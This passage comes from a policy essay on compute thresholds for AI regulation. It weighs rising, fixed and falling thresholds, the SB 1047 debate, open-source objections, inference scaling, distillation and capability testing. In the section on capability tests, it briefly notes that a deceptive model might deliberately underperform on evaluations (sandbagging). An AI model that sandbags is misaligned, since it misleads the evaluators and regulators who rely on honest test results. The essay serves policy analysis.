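| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | Kumar and Manning, 90% interval | 45 to 148 in total by the end of 2028 |
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI, median | 80 in total by 2028, 235 by 2030 |
| One tenth of the largest run | Kumar and Manning, median | 14 to 16 new models each year, 2025 to 2028 |
| One tenth of the largest run | Epoch AI, median | 11 new models in 2030 |

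The table gives running totals for the fixed thresholds but yearly additions for the relative ones. At 14 to 16 models a year, a relative threshold would cover about 60 models in four years, which is within Kumar and Manning's range for the number of models above 10^26 by the end of 2028. The advantage of a relative threshold is that the yearly workload stays nearly flat, while under a fixed one it keeps growing. Even that advantage depends on how many companies stay close to the leader. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56 models near the size of the largest training run.

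A threshold of this kind would let one company's decision change the legal threshold for all the others. Suppose the largest run is 10^26 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 10^25, and a company then trains a model with 5 × 10^26. The threshold rises to 5 × 10^25, and a developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 no longer has to report it, although nothing about that model has changed. A definition by rank would be less sensitive to one very large run. For example, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that was among the top ten by training compute when it came out.

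Either definition requires regulators to know how much compute the leading models used, and companies don't always publish this. Epoch AI found too little information to directly estimate the compute for several models that were probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A government could demand the figures, but it would have no authority over a foreign company that doesn't sell its models in that country. In any case, Heim and Koessler would let regulators override an automatic threshold as they learn more about the risks.

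A more efficient developer can also stay below a relative threshold while coming close to the leaders in capability. Once Grok-3 had passed 10^26 FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have been above 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, used only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Supporters can answer that larger developers had already built models at least as capable, so the threshold would have caught any new danger in those models first. This is a good answer if the only aim is to discover dangerous capabilities, but a government may also want to know who else has them.

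### Dangerous capabilities below a rising threshold

The access effect is the main safety objection to a rising threshold. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz argue that dangerous capabilities will spread even if the leading companies never share their models, because cheaper training lets others build their own. In their example, a large developer reaches a dangerous capability X first. By the time a smaller company reaches X, the large developer has moved on to a more dangerous capability, Y. If the threshold has risen with the frontier, the regulator is now testing for Y and may receive no report about the smaller company's model.

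If the threshold rises with the largest training runs, the capability a developer can reach without crossing it grows very quickly. Suppose again that the largest runs grow fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold. If the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP, a run just below it two years later has an effective compute of about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. A developer could then train, without reporting it, a model that two years earlier would have needed 144 times as much compute as the original threshold.

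Testing frontier models still helps, because it shows governments which capabilities are coming. Heim and Pilz describe a "critical period" between the leader's discovery of a capability and the point at which many others can reproduce it. During this period, governments could learn from the leading companies, and the companies could use their more advanced models to build defences, for example by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before others can exploit them with weaker models. This kind of defence may not work in biotechnology, where a capable model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. For such dangers, Heim and Pilz want governments to be ready to delay the spread of the capability, including through tighter control of access to compute.

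Transformer's essay leaves this problem open. Its closing note acknowledges that in the long term governments might want to raise thresholds, so that they cover only frontier models, or lower them, because dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller ones. The essay deals only with detecting new capabilities when they first emerge.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that governments could use more than one threshold, each with its own duties. A rising threshold could require developers of the largest models to search broadly for unknown dangers. Once that search had found a dangerous capability, a second threshold could require a test for that capability alone and fall as algorithms improved. The falling threshold would eventually cover small developers that the rising one exempts, but they would only have to run a known test.

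## The open-source case against a falling threshold

Safety advocates often assure developers of open models that they may publish any model too weak to help someone cause a catastrophe. But the law sets the limit as a number of training operations, and developers plan around that number. If it falls every year, the training runs they may do freely get smaller. A project that needed no approval when it began may need an evaluation or a licence by the time it ends, although the developer has done nothing new. Open developers therefore doubt the assurance, since officials can keep lowering the threshold until it covers every useful open model.

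Open-source advocates also argue that a falling threshold would mostly burden small developers. A high threshold covers only the richest companies, but as it falls it reaches small firms, university groups and volunteer projects, which have the least money for lawyers and auditors. The large companies already comply, so they would lose little. Over time, more people would have to depend on a few companies whose models outsiders can't inspect or modify.

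Few advocates of open models have written about indexed thresholds, which move over time by a stated rule. Their most direct statements date from the 2024 fight over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, because early versions of the bill contained something very close to an indexed threshold.

### The clause that tracked capability

Until June 2024, SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model likely to have "similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks compared with a 10^26-operation model of 2024. Under this performance test, the compute at which a model became covered would have fallen as algorithms improved, without any official announcing a new threshold.

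The developer of a covered model had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and certify compliance under penalty of perjury. A developer could avoid these duties by claiming a limited duty exemption before training, if the new model would be no more capable than one that already had the exemption, or than an uncovered model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities.

The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, criticized the bill's performance test in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, calling the benchmarks undefined. The statement noted that no openly available model had yet reached 10^26 operations, though the open ecosystem might, and said the bill seemed intended to "freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level".

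The charge is accurate for models that stay free of duties. At the growth rates assumed earlier, the largest run has 144 times its original effective compute after two years, while the most capable model that anyone can publish without paperwork has not improved. But a developer could publish a model above the 2024 level by claiming the exemption, and the argument was over whether anyone could get it. The Alliance thought few models would qualify, because the developer had to decide before training. The bill also counted hazardous capabilities that outside experts could add later by fine-tuning, and fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything".

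From the New World's *Block SB 1047* objected that the bill might cover a model for matching the 2024 level on any one of several unnamed benchmarks. If so, the bill could have covered a small model that was trained to do well on a single test but was not generally capable.

Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, came closest to discussing algorithmic efficiency. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) predicted that models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations would soon match the performance of a current model trained with 10^26, so the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". This is true of the bill's performance test, which covered models that matched that performance, but not of a fixed compute threshold, which developers are less likely to cross as they need fewer operations. Legislators had already removed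 the performance test two weeks before Midha's interview appeared. The amended bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

Some critics welcomed the change. The researcher Nathan Lambert called the new definition "much more reasonable" in Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, though he still opposed the bill. He doubted that a regulator could get any threshold right in a field that moves this fast.

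### Fear of the next change

Removing the clause did not end the argument, because officials could still change the threshold. In an August letter to state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, a16z (2024) called the bill's threshold "arbitrary and shifting". From January 2027, a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, could revise the definition of a covered model, and a16z saw no requirements or guardrails on how it would do so. The firm feared that more and more startups would come under the agency's authority.

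Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, had a similar worry about developers who modify other people's models. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng (2024) wrote that an unelected board could "arbitrarily change the computation threshold" at which fine-tuning brought a developer under its oversight. Small teams might then have to hire an auditor. He expected companies hostile to open source to lobby the board for changes that made compliance more expensive, while open-source contributors without revenue could not afford their own lobbyists.

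These complaints are more about officials' discretion to change the threshold than about the direction of the change. The evidence a16z gave for a shifting threshold described a fixed one. The firm pointed out that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year and that at least three models had passed 3 × 10^25 operations, when none had 16 months earlier. As training runs grow, more models will pass a threshold even if officials never change it. The bill also used the 3 × 10^25 figure only for fine-tuning a model that was already covered, whereas the three models were trained from scratch with less than 10^26 operations.

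The dollar figure also limited what the agency could do to small developers. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, only the legislature could change the $100 million minimum. A model had to meet both the compute and cost tests to be covered, so lowering the compute threshold could not have brought in a model that cost less. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, explained in *Guide to SB 1047* that in a later version the compute test could only exclude models. By September the bill also had a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Wiener presented this as a response to the open-source community.

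After the veto, the complaint extended to fixed thresholds. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, examines bills in California, New York and other states that exempt cheap or low-compute models from liability. It calls these exemptions a "regulatory cliff" near or behind the frontier. Open models improve until they reach the cliff, as they already have in the EU, and their developers then face uncertain liability with no clear way to comply. Because developers want to publish better models each year, even a fixed threshold can end their freedom to publish. A falling threshold would do so sooner.

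### Small developers and the concentration of power

Much of the cost of compliance does not depend on the size of the model. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Jeremy Howard (2024), who runs a small AI laboratory, listed fees, audits and legal counsel, and thought they would deter newcomers and leave established corporations with more power. Midha called SB-1047 a "regressive tax" on innovation because small companies lack the large legal teams that big companies have.

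A falling threshold makes compliance costs more regressive. Suppose that testing and legal work cost $200,000 for every model above the threshold. For a run at the European threshold, which costs about $7 million, that adds 3%. If the threshold falls to a third of its level each year to match gains in algorithmic efficiency, and each dollar buys 40% more compute every year, a run at the threshold would cost about $400,000 after two years, and the same work would add 50%. At that price, many university groups would stay under the threshold or give up.

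The progress that lowers the threshold also helps these groups. A group with $400,000 could train with about 6 × 10^23 operations at the start. Two years later it can afford twice as many operations and gets nine times as much from each, so its model improves as if it had used nearly 18 times the compute. Under the falling threshold it can still publish all of that improvement freely, and loses only the freedom to go further without paperwork. The threshold may not affect a small developer far below it for years, but every reduction will affect one already close to it.

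Legislators can protect small developers with a minimum based on spending or revenue. Wiener had promised that SB 1047 would let startups "continue innovating unimpeded". Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, a newsletter commentary, criticized many of the bill's opponents for ignoring its $100 million and $10 million minimums. California used revenue instead in SB 53, a narrower bill that followed in 2025. A California Assembly analysis explains that legislators added a minimum of $100 million in annual revenue to spare smaller startups, and an Assembly analysis of a later version puts the minimum at $500 million. Developers who exceed only the compute threshold must still provide a lighter transparency report.

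A revenue minimum of this kind addresses the complaint about small firms but defeats the purpose of the falling threshold. If a firm with little revenue trains a dangerous model cheaply, the strictest duties no longer apply to it.

It also does not help small firms that depend on models published by large ones. The AI Alliance argued that compliance costs might discourage large companies from releasing their weights, which would leave smaller ones without those models to build on. It later said the bill would increase reliance on proprietary systems. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would "shackle" open-source development because developers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might have to switch off.

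The amended bill dealt with part of this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. A duty to monitor or recall downloaded copies amounts to a ban on open release above the line, because nobody can do either. But if the only duty is to test the model and publish the results, an open developer can comply as well as anyone.

The companies warning about concentration have their own interests. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that a16z and the startup investor Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI, and suggested that large technology companies opposed SB 1047 because it was aimed at them. That weakens the claim that the bill would favor incumbents, but it does not show that a lower threshold would spare small developers, because the bill those companies opposed had a $100 million minimum.

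Scale would concentrate the industry even without regulation. The AI Frontiers commentator fears a "digital feudalism" in which everyone rents AI from a handful of firms, but concedes that only a few well-funded companies may be able to build frontier models, and that they may not share them for long. Compliance costs would add to this concentration, but nobody in this debate has measured by how much.

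### Two meanings of moving the goalposts

Midha also asked how a developer could prove a negative "when the goalposts keep moving". He was referring to the duty to show that a model could not enable vaguely defined harms, which has nothing to do with the number of operations. The accusation of moving the goalposts can mean that officials changed the standard, which is the level of capability at which duties begin, or that they changed only the number used as a proxy for that level.

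If algorithms improve threefold in a year and the regulator lowers a threshold of 10^25 operations to 3.3 × 10^24, a developer using the new methods can still freely publish a model as capable as any that could be freely published the year before. The lower threshold reduces only the amount of compute allowed, which is a proxy for capability.

If the regulator instead lowers the threshold to 10^24, the best model exempt from the duties has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24, less than a third of what was exempt a year earlier. Some models that anyone could have published without duties in the first year are now subject to them. Roughly, a cut equal to the efficiency gain changes only the proxy, and any larger cut also tightens the standard.

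A constant-capability index therefore avoids the more serious objection, but it can still hurt a developer who planned around the published threshold. A volunteer project might spend a year collecting donated computing time for a run of 8 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold of 10^25, and by then the threshold could have fallen to 3.3 × 10^24. If the volunteers use the methods they planned, their model will be well over the new threshold, though it would have been exempt a year earlier. The index gives the wrong result here because it is based on the assumption that everyone has adopted the new methods.

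The volunteers could switch to the new methods, train the same model with only 2.7 × 10^24 operations, and be below the threshold again. They would lose the time spent redesigning and testing the run, and might have no use for two thirds of the donated compute. Advance notice, or an exemption for projects already under way, would avoid much of this.

Open developers can switch to better methods only if those methods are public, however, and leading companies have become reluctant to publish theirs. Suppose the regulator's index tracks efficiency at those companies, which triples each year, while open developers, working from published research, only double theirs. After three years the threshold has fallen 27-fold, but open developers have become only eight times as efficient. The best model they can publish freely then has an effective compute of about 3 × 10^24 operations, down from 10^25.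 The standard has tightened by more than two thirds for them, even though the regulator has tracked the companies' progress accurately. An index that treated open developers fairly would have to use the efficiency of methods available to them, but the threshold would then fall too slowly to hold the leading companies to the same standard.

### What the published number promised

Safety advocates reply that a fixed threshold also changes the rule over time, in developers' favour and without a vote. When legislators dropped the performance test, Mowshowitz complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*: "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." Cheaper compute would let developers buy more operations before reaching the $100 million threshold, and better algorithms would let them get more capability from each operation.

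Mowshowitz cites an estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, so $100 million bought 1.4 × 10^26. If each year a dollar buys 40% more compute and algorithms improve threefold, $100 million buys 2.8 × 10^26 operations two years later, with an effective compute of about 2.5 × 10^27. A developer could then train a model with 25 times the effective compute of the original 10^26 threshold without being covered. The amended bill raised the $100 million every year with consumer prices, so legislators were willing to index the dollar figure but not the number of operations.

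Mowshowitz hoped that the change would make little practical difference. The largest developers would pass $100 million anyway, and those behind them could have claimed the exemption under the old text. If he was right, a promise to regulate only the largest companies would reduce safety only slightly, as long as those companies reach dangerous capabilities first. It would reduce safety more once others can reach the same capabilities cheaply.

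At least one developer of open models shares part of this concern. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warns that models below a compute threshold may increasingly outperform models above it while receiving less oversight. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, had already overtaken Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Parameter counts are an imperfect guide to training compute, because a small model can be trained on far more data, but the example still illustrates the trend. Cohere suggests that policymakers consider "dynamic rather than static thresholds". This does not necessarily mean Cohere wants thresholds to fall, since a threshold that rises with the frontier is also dynamic.

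Open developers can answer that the threshold they were promised was a number of operations. They can count operations before they start, but they have no comparable way to measure capability in advance. A law that sets a number of operations is hard to plan around if regulators later treat that number as a stand-in for capability, especially for people who can't afford lawyers.

The strength of this answer depends on what legislators promised. The European AI Act lists algorithmic improvement as a reason to adjust its threshold, so anyone who read the Act had notice that the number could change. SB 1047 gave similar notice before the amendment. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, Mowshowitz told developers that they need "not do anything at all" if a model was under 10^26 operations and not expected to match the best of 2024, so his assurance already depended on capability. Once legislators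 removed that condition and left only fixed figures, developers had much better grounds for relying on the figures.

The harder objection is that the people who judge capability often want the threshold lowered. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from threefold to sixtyfold, so a regulator who wants to hold capability constant could cite research for lowering a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^24 or to 1.7 × 10^23 after one year. If the true gain is threefold, the lower figure is twenty times stricter than constant capability requires, but the regulator can still describe it as a routine update. Open developers cannot tell the difference unless they can check the measurements or trust whoever made them.

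Some proposals for a falling threshold, including those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues, also deliberately add a safety margin. These margins may be prudent, particularly where a mistake can't be undone, but they forbid models that nobody has shown to be dangerous. A developer who was told that everything below the danger line would stay unrestricted can fairly object that the standard itself is now stricter.

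## The case for regulating by something other than training compute

Lowering, holding and raising a compute threshold all assume that training compute remains a usable proxy for danger. Critics who reject that assumption care little whether the threshold goes up or down. Policymakers have begun to take their view into account. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It advises lawmakers to prepare to replace the metric as well as update its value.

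### Compute as a cost

AI policy writer Dean Ball argued against the metric in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), comparing compute thresholds with Dodd-Frank, an American banking law that treats banks differently according to how much capital they hold. Size rules like this distort incentives, but firms generally want to grow, so few will shrink to escape them. Compute, however, is an expense that AI developers would try to reduce even without a law, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so.

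Ball thinks this pressure comes from every part of the industry. Startups, universities and Chinese laboratories under export controls have little compute and must use it well, while the largest companies can save millions of dollars from a tiny gain in efficiency. Cohere had just released an open model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one eighteenth as many parameters. Japan's Sakana AI had merged existing open models into a better one without training anything from scratch.

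Ball concludes that a compute threshold fails whether regulators raise it or leave it unchanged. If they raise it as frontier models use more compute, it covers only the largest firms, which in his view already test their models seriously, while smaller firms soon reach the same capabilities below it. If they leave it near 10^26 operations, it eventually covers much of the industry. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* supports the second prediction, with a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Ball would keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs but stop using compute to trigger regulation of models. He would rely instead on amendments to existing laws, voluntary technical standards and shared red-teaming practices.

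Ball doesn't discuss lowering the threshold, but his objection to raising it is the main argument for lowering it. If smaller firms soon reach dangerous capabilities with less compute, a falling threshold would cover them. He also objects to keeping the threshold fixed because the burden of regulation would spread to more firms, and a falling threshold would spread it further. How much that matters depends on the duties the threshold triggers. Ball was weighing government oversight of much of the industry against the lack of obvious harm from the models of early 2024, and a short report is a much lighter burden than a licence.

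The argument about incentives is weaker. A company that halves the compute for a $70 million run saves $35 million with or without a law, so a reporting requirement adds little incentive, though a ban would add a lot. Leading developers have also used their efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to cut spending. Heim and Koessler treat better algorithms as natural progress rather than evasion. Cohere describes a more troubling form of gaming, in which a developer keeps training compute just below the threshold and improves the model with techniques that add little to the compute total.

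### An unstable link between compute and risk

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research arm, made the most detailed case against regulating by training compute. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for any fixed number. Part of her evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Among models with at most 13 billion parameters, the average of the best daily scores rose from about 39% to 77% over two years. Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model from Cohere, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

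Hooker attributes these gains to several changes. Developers removed duplicates and low-quality material from their training data, so they needed less data. They taught models to follow instructions, reason in steps, use software tools and look up documents, all of which take little or no additional training compute. New architectures can also change the relationship between compute and performance, as the transformer did. Hooker expects this to happen again, because current networks use much of their extra compute to learn rare features of the data.

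Hooker also doubts that anyone can say where a threshold should be, because scaling laws predict a model's loss, not the specific dangerous abilities that worry regulators. Researchers often fit these laws to fewer than a hundred models. Code-writing performance has followed a fairly regular curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have been much more erratic. The American order's separate, lower threshold for biological models shows the difficulty. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold, yet Hooker saw no sign that models of that size were decidedly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

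Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of compute thresholds, which is to serve only as an initial filter that can tolerate some errors. Hooker's evidence also covers two different problems. The first is that better data and architectures reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, which a falling threshold is designed to offset. The second is that tools, retrieval and step-by-step reasoning make a model more capable after training. For example, a user can paste sensitive biological data into a model with a long context window, and no threshold on training compute would capture the resulting gain in ability.

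Hooker proposes a percentile instead of a fixed number. Regulators would combine several measures into an index of risk, compare similar kinds of model with one another, and audit the top 5% to 10% each year. She points to the European Union's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises with wages. The workload would be predictable, but the number of audits would not depend on how many models were dangerous. If developers released 1,000 models in a year, regulators would audit at most 100, even if 200 were dangerous, and at least 50, even if none were. To rank the models, regulators would also need data on every one, including those from the small developers the rule is supposed to leave alone.

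### Capability bought at the time of use

A trained model also uses compute each time it answers a question, a process called inference, and letting it compute for longer can improve its answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved on a difficult mathematics test both with more training after the initial run and with more compute for each problem.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that this could break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. Earlier research found that multiplying inference compute by ten often improved performance as much as multiplying pre-training compute by somewhere between three and ten. Ord suggests a rule of thumb in the middle. If C is a model's pre-training compute and m is the factor by which somebody increases its inference compute, the model performs like one trained with

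C × m^0.7

operations. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines this problem in MIRI's draft treaty. By Ord's rule, an unmonitored model trained with just under 10^22 FLOP would match one trained at the treaty's 10^24 limit if its user multiplied inference compute by about 700. The research behind the rule is consistent with any multiplier from 100 to 10,000.

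Such large multiples often don't work, because many techniques stop benefiting from more computing time beyond some limit. In Ord's view, a user who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute would probably waste most of it. But that limit is rising. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, and Ord thought that a research tool built on o3 might already outperform a system pre-trained on 10^26 FLOP. The benefit is greatest for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and for long tasks with many steps.

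In 2024, Heim and Koessler did not expect improvements made after pre-training to let a model skip several generations. They noted that some of these techniques work better on larger models. If that remains true, the models with the most training compute will still tend to be the most capable, and a threshold can still identify them. But a threshold can't guarantee that a model below it stays below a given level of ability, and a regulator needs that guarantee to promise unrestricted publication.

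Ord sees some reassurance in the cost of running open-weight models. Whoever runs the model pays for the extra inference every time, so a published model that needs a lot of it spreads dangerous capabilities less widely than one whose developer paid for everything during training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* disputes how long this protection lasts, pointing out that the price of reaching a given capability falls rapidly. Somebody who wants the answer to one important question can also afford far more inference per question than a company serving millions of people, and the developer of an open model can't control how much compute that person uses.

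Regulators could count inference compute toward the threshold. Ord objects that current thresholds are meant to "regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". If inference counted, the same weights could be above the threshold on a large cluster and below it on a laptop. He suggests keeping a training threshold of 10^26 for all models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to use long reasoning. The law would then have to define that kind of training, and he concedes that the line would be less clear.

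### Training after pre-training

Developers teach models to reason at length mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This is a form of post-training, which Heim and Koessler would leave out of the compute count. When they wrote, they knew of no general-purpose model whose post-training had used more than about 14% as much compute as its pre-training.

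The European total includes post-training, but it counts all operations equally. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that different kinds of training turn compute into capability at different rates, and that reasoning training probably gives the higher marginal return in current frontier models. Of two models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the one whose developer used more of that compute for reasoning training may therefore be far better at mathematics. Users cannot always make up for missing reinforcement learning with more inference, because reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks that no amount of extra inference would make possible.

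According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first model in the GPT series trained with less compute than its immediate predecessor, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. The exact figures are uncertain, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5.

Even a temporary exception to the pattern that the most capable models use the most training compute causes trouble for a threshold tied to the largest training run. Such a threshold would have risen with GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's next flagship used less compute and came closer to falling below it. The exception also weakens the argument that regulators can find new dangers by examining the largest runs, since that argument depends on the same pattern. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance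 of AI, where Heim and Koessler worked, warns that the assumptions behind training-compute rules may be breaking down.

Distillation creates another gap. A developer uses a large model, the teacher, to produce answers or worked solutions, then trains a smaller model, the student, on them. The student acquires some of the teacher's ability with much less compute. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10^26 FLOP, then uses 10^23 to generate examples and 5 × 10^24 to train the student. The student's total, including the synthetic data, is 5.1 × 10^24, about half the European threshold. But the student depends on a training run about twenty times larger. If a different company trained the student, it may not know how much compute went into the teacher.

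Some inference compute is still recorded. Ord distinguishes inference during deployment from inference during training, in which a laboratory can let a model reason at length, keep its best solutions and train a new base model on them. If much of the industry did this, pre-training might start to grow quickly again, and training compute would regain some of its value as a measure. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that regulators require more transparency and monitor data, inference compute and algorithmic innovation. Regulators would learn more from this than from a single number, but they would need far more staff and access.

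### Effective compute

The most natural replacement for training compute is effective compute, the number of operations older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. Heim and Koessler give the example of a model with four times the effective compute of GPT-4, as measured by test loss (the error on text outside the training data). If regulators could measure each model's effective compute, they could set a fixed threshold that would not need adjusting as algorithms improve.

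Effective compute is hard to regulate by because the estimate depends on how the regulator measures performance. Test loss changes smoothly and is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do in the world, so it shares much of the weakness of training compute. Benchmarks of real tasks are closer to what matters, but scores can jump, and developers can train models for the tests or make them deliberately do badly. The same model might have four times GPT-4's effective compute on one test and twenty times on another. Researchers haven't agreed on which test to use, whether to apply it before or after post-training, or which prompting techniques to allow.

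Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators not to use effective compute for now. Developers can measure it only after training, and an outside body would need information about the model that might reveal the company's algorithmic secrets. They consider it more useful inside companies, which have the access to measure it and can use it to decide when a model in training needs another safety test. Heim and Koessler think effective compute could one day be used for AI as GDP per person is used for economies, if researchers standardised it, perhaps with an agreed set of benchmarks.

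This advice also applies, less strongly, to a threshold that falls as algorithms improve. Such a threshold uses one industry-wide average efficiency gain to convert training compute into effective compute. Regulators would not need each company's secrets, and developers would know the threshold before training. But someone would still have to choose the performance measure, and a model much more efficient than average would still fall below the threshold.

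### Testing what a model can do

Regulators who test directly for dangerous capabilities don't need to work out how the compute was used. A good test measures the combined effect of pre-training, reinforcement learning, distillation and software tools, because it examines the finished system. Heim and Koessler regard capability as a better proxy for risk than compute, though still an imperfect one.

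The objections to regulating by capability tests are practical. In 2024 the field of capability testing was about a year old, and even mathematics had several competing benchmarks for similar abilities. A company can choose favourable tests or make a model underperform on purpose (sandbagging), and a deceptive model might sandbag on its own. Outside evaluators need more access than someone who only checks compute records. Thorough tests are expensive, and long reasoning makes them more so. If a dangerous ability appears only when a model gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the evaluator has to pay for that compute to find it.

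Tests also come after training, which is too late for a government that wants to stop dangerous training runs. The delay matters less for a law that restricts the release of open weights, because publication is the irreversible step and a developer can test a finished model before publishing it. A rule that restricted release based on test results would implement conditional openness much more directly than a limit on training operations, but it wouldn't protect against theft of the model or misuse inside the company before the tests were complete.

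A law based on tests must still specify who has to take them, and Heim and Koessler keep compute as the first step in deciding that.

### Company size and number of users

A law can instead select developers by size, much as the EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can consider the number of registered users when deciding whether a model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk. The Commission presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Heim and Koessler suggest combining user numbers with training compute to cover the most widely used models.

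User numbers work better as a threshold for online services than for open-weight models. A company knows how many people have accounts, but not how many run copies of its model that others have downloaded, modified and shared again. There is also no user count before release, when it would be most useful.

American states have turned to revenue, with Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53 both setting a minimum of $500 million. If California cut its compute threshold a thousandfold but kept its revenue minimum, a volunteer project or a startup with $5 million in sales would still be exempt from the strictest duties, though it might now owe the lighter transparency report. Much of the open-source community's fear of a falling threshold is about audits and lawyers, and a revenue test spares small developers most of that wherever legislators set the compute threshold.

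Regulators also wouldn't have to revise a revenue test each time the technology changed, because a company's revenue doesn't fall when it moves spending from pre-training to reinforcement learning or inference. Companies have little reason to keep their revenue low, as Ball's comparison with banking suggests. If revenue alone brought a company under the law, the company would have to assess its distilled and heavily post-trained models along with its largest ones. SB 53 doesn't go that far, because a company also has to cross the compute threshold.

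But revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger of its models. A laboratory can raise billions from investors before it has any revenue, though lawmakers could cover it by counting spending on AI research instead. Neither test would cover a small group that cheaply reproduces a dangerous capability.

### The limits of a falling threshold

An index corrects for algorithms that need less training compute, but not for extra inference compute. Suppose the threshold begins at 10^25 FLOP, algorithms improve threefold a year, and after two years the regulator lowers the threshold to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A model trained just below the new threshold has an effective compute of about 10^25 FLOP. If its user then multiplies inference compute by 1,000 and Ord's rule holds, the model performs like one trained with about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute.

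The regulator could offset this too by dividing the threshold by another 126, to about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 at which the Commission usually begins to treat a model as general-purpose. The lower threshold would cover thousands of small models that nobody will run at such expense, or that would stop improving long before the thousandfold increase. Improvements in training methods across the industry can justify lowering the threshold for everyone. Gains from long reasoning, tools or a stronger teacher vary by model and user, and regulators can only find them by examining the models involved.

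## How fast algorithms improve, and whether an index could use the figure

A regulator who wants to lower a threshold as algorithms improve needs a value for g, the yearly efficiency factor in the index formula. Published estimates range from about 1.5 to 60, partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers measure different things and call them all algorithmic progress.

An index that holds capability constant must use the rate of catch-up progress, which is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities. Forecasters often want to know how much algorithmic progress improves the most capable models, and that rate may be quite different. Unlike a developer at the frontier, a developer who is catching up knows that the goal is reachable, can copy published methods and can train on the output of a stronger model.

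### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

The most familiar figure, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year (range 1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a rate of two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study.

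This estimate leaves out post-training, and its data stop before developers began training models to reason at length. Anson Ho, its lead author, has since become more doubtful about it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he gives an interval of 1.5 to 64, recalculated with updated data. He also concedes that the statistical model assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Yet Whitfill and two colleagues also arrived at threefold in their own estimate, with an interval of 2 to 40.

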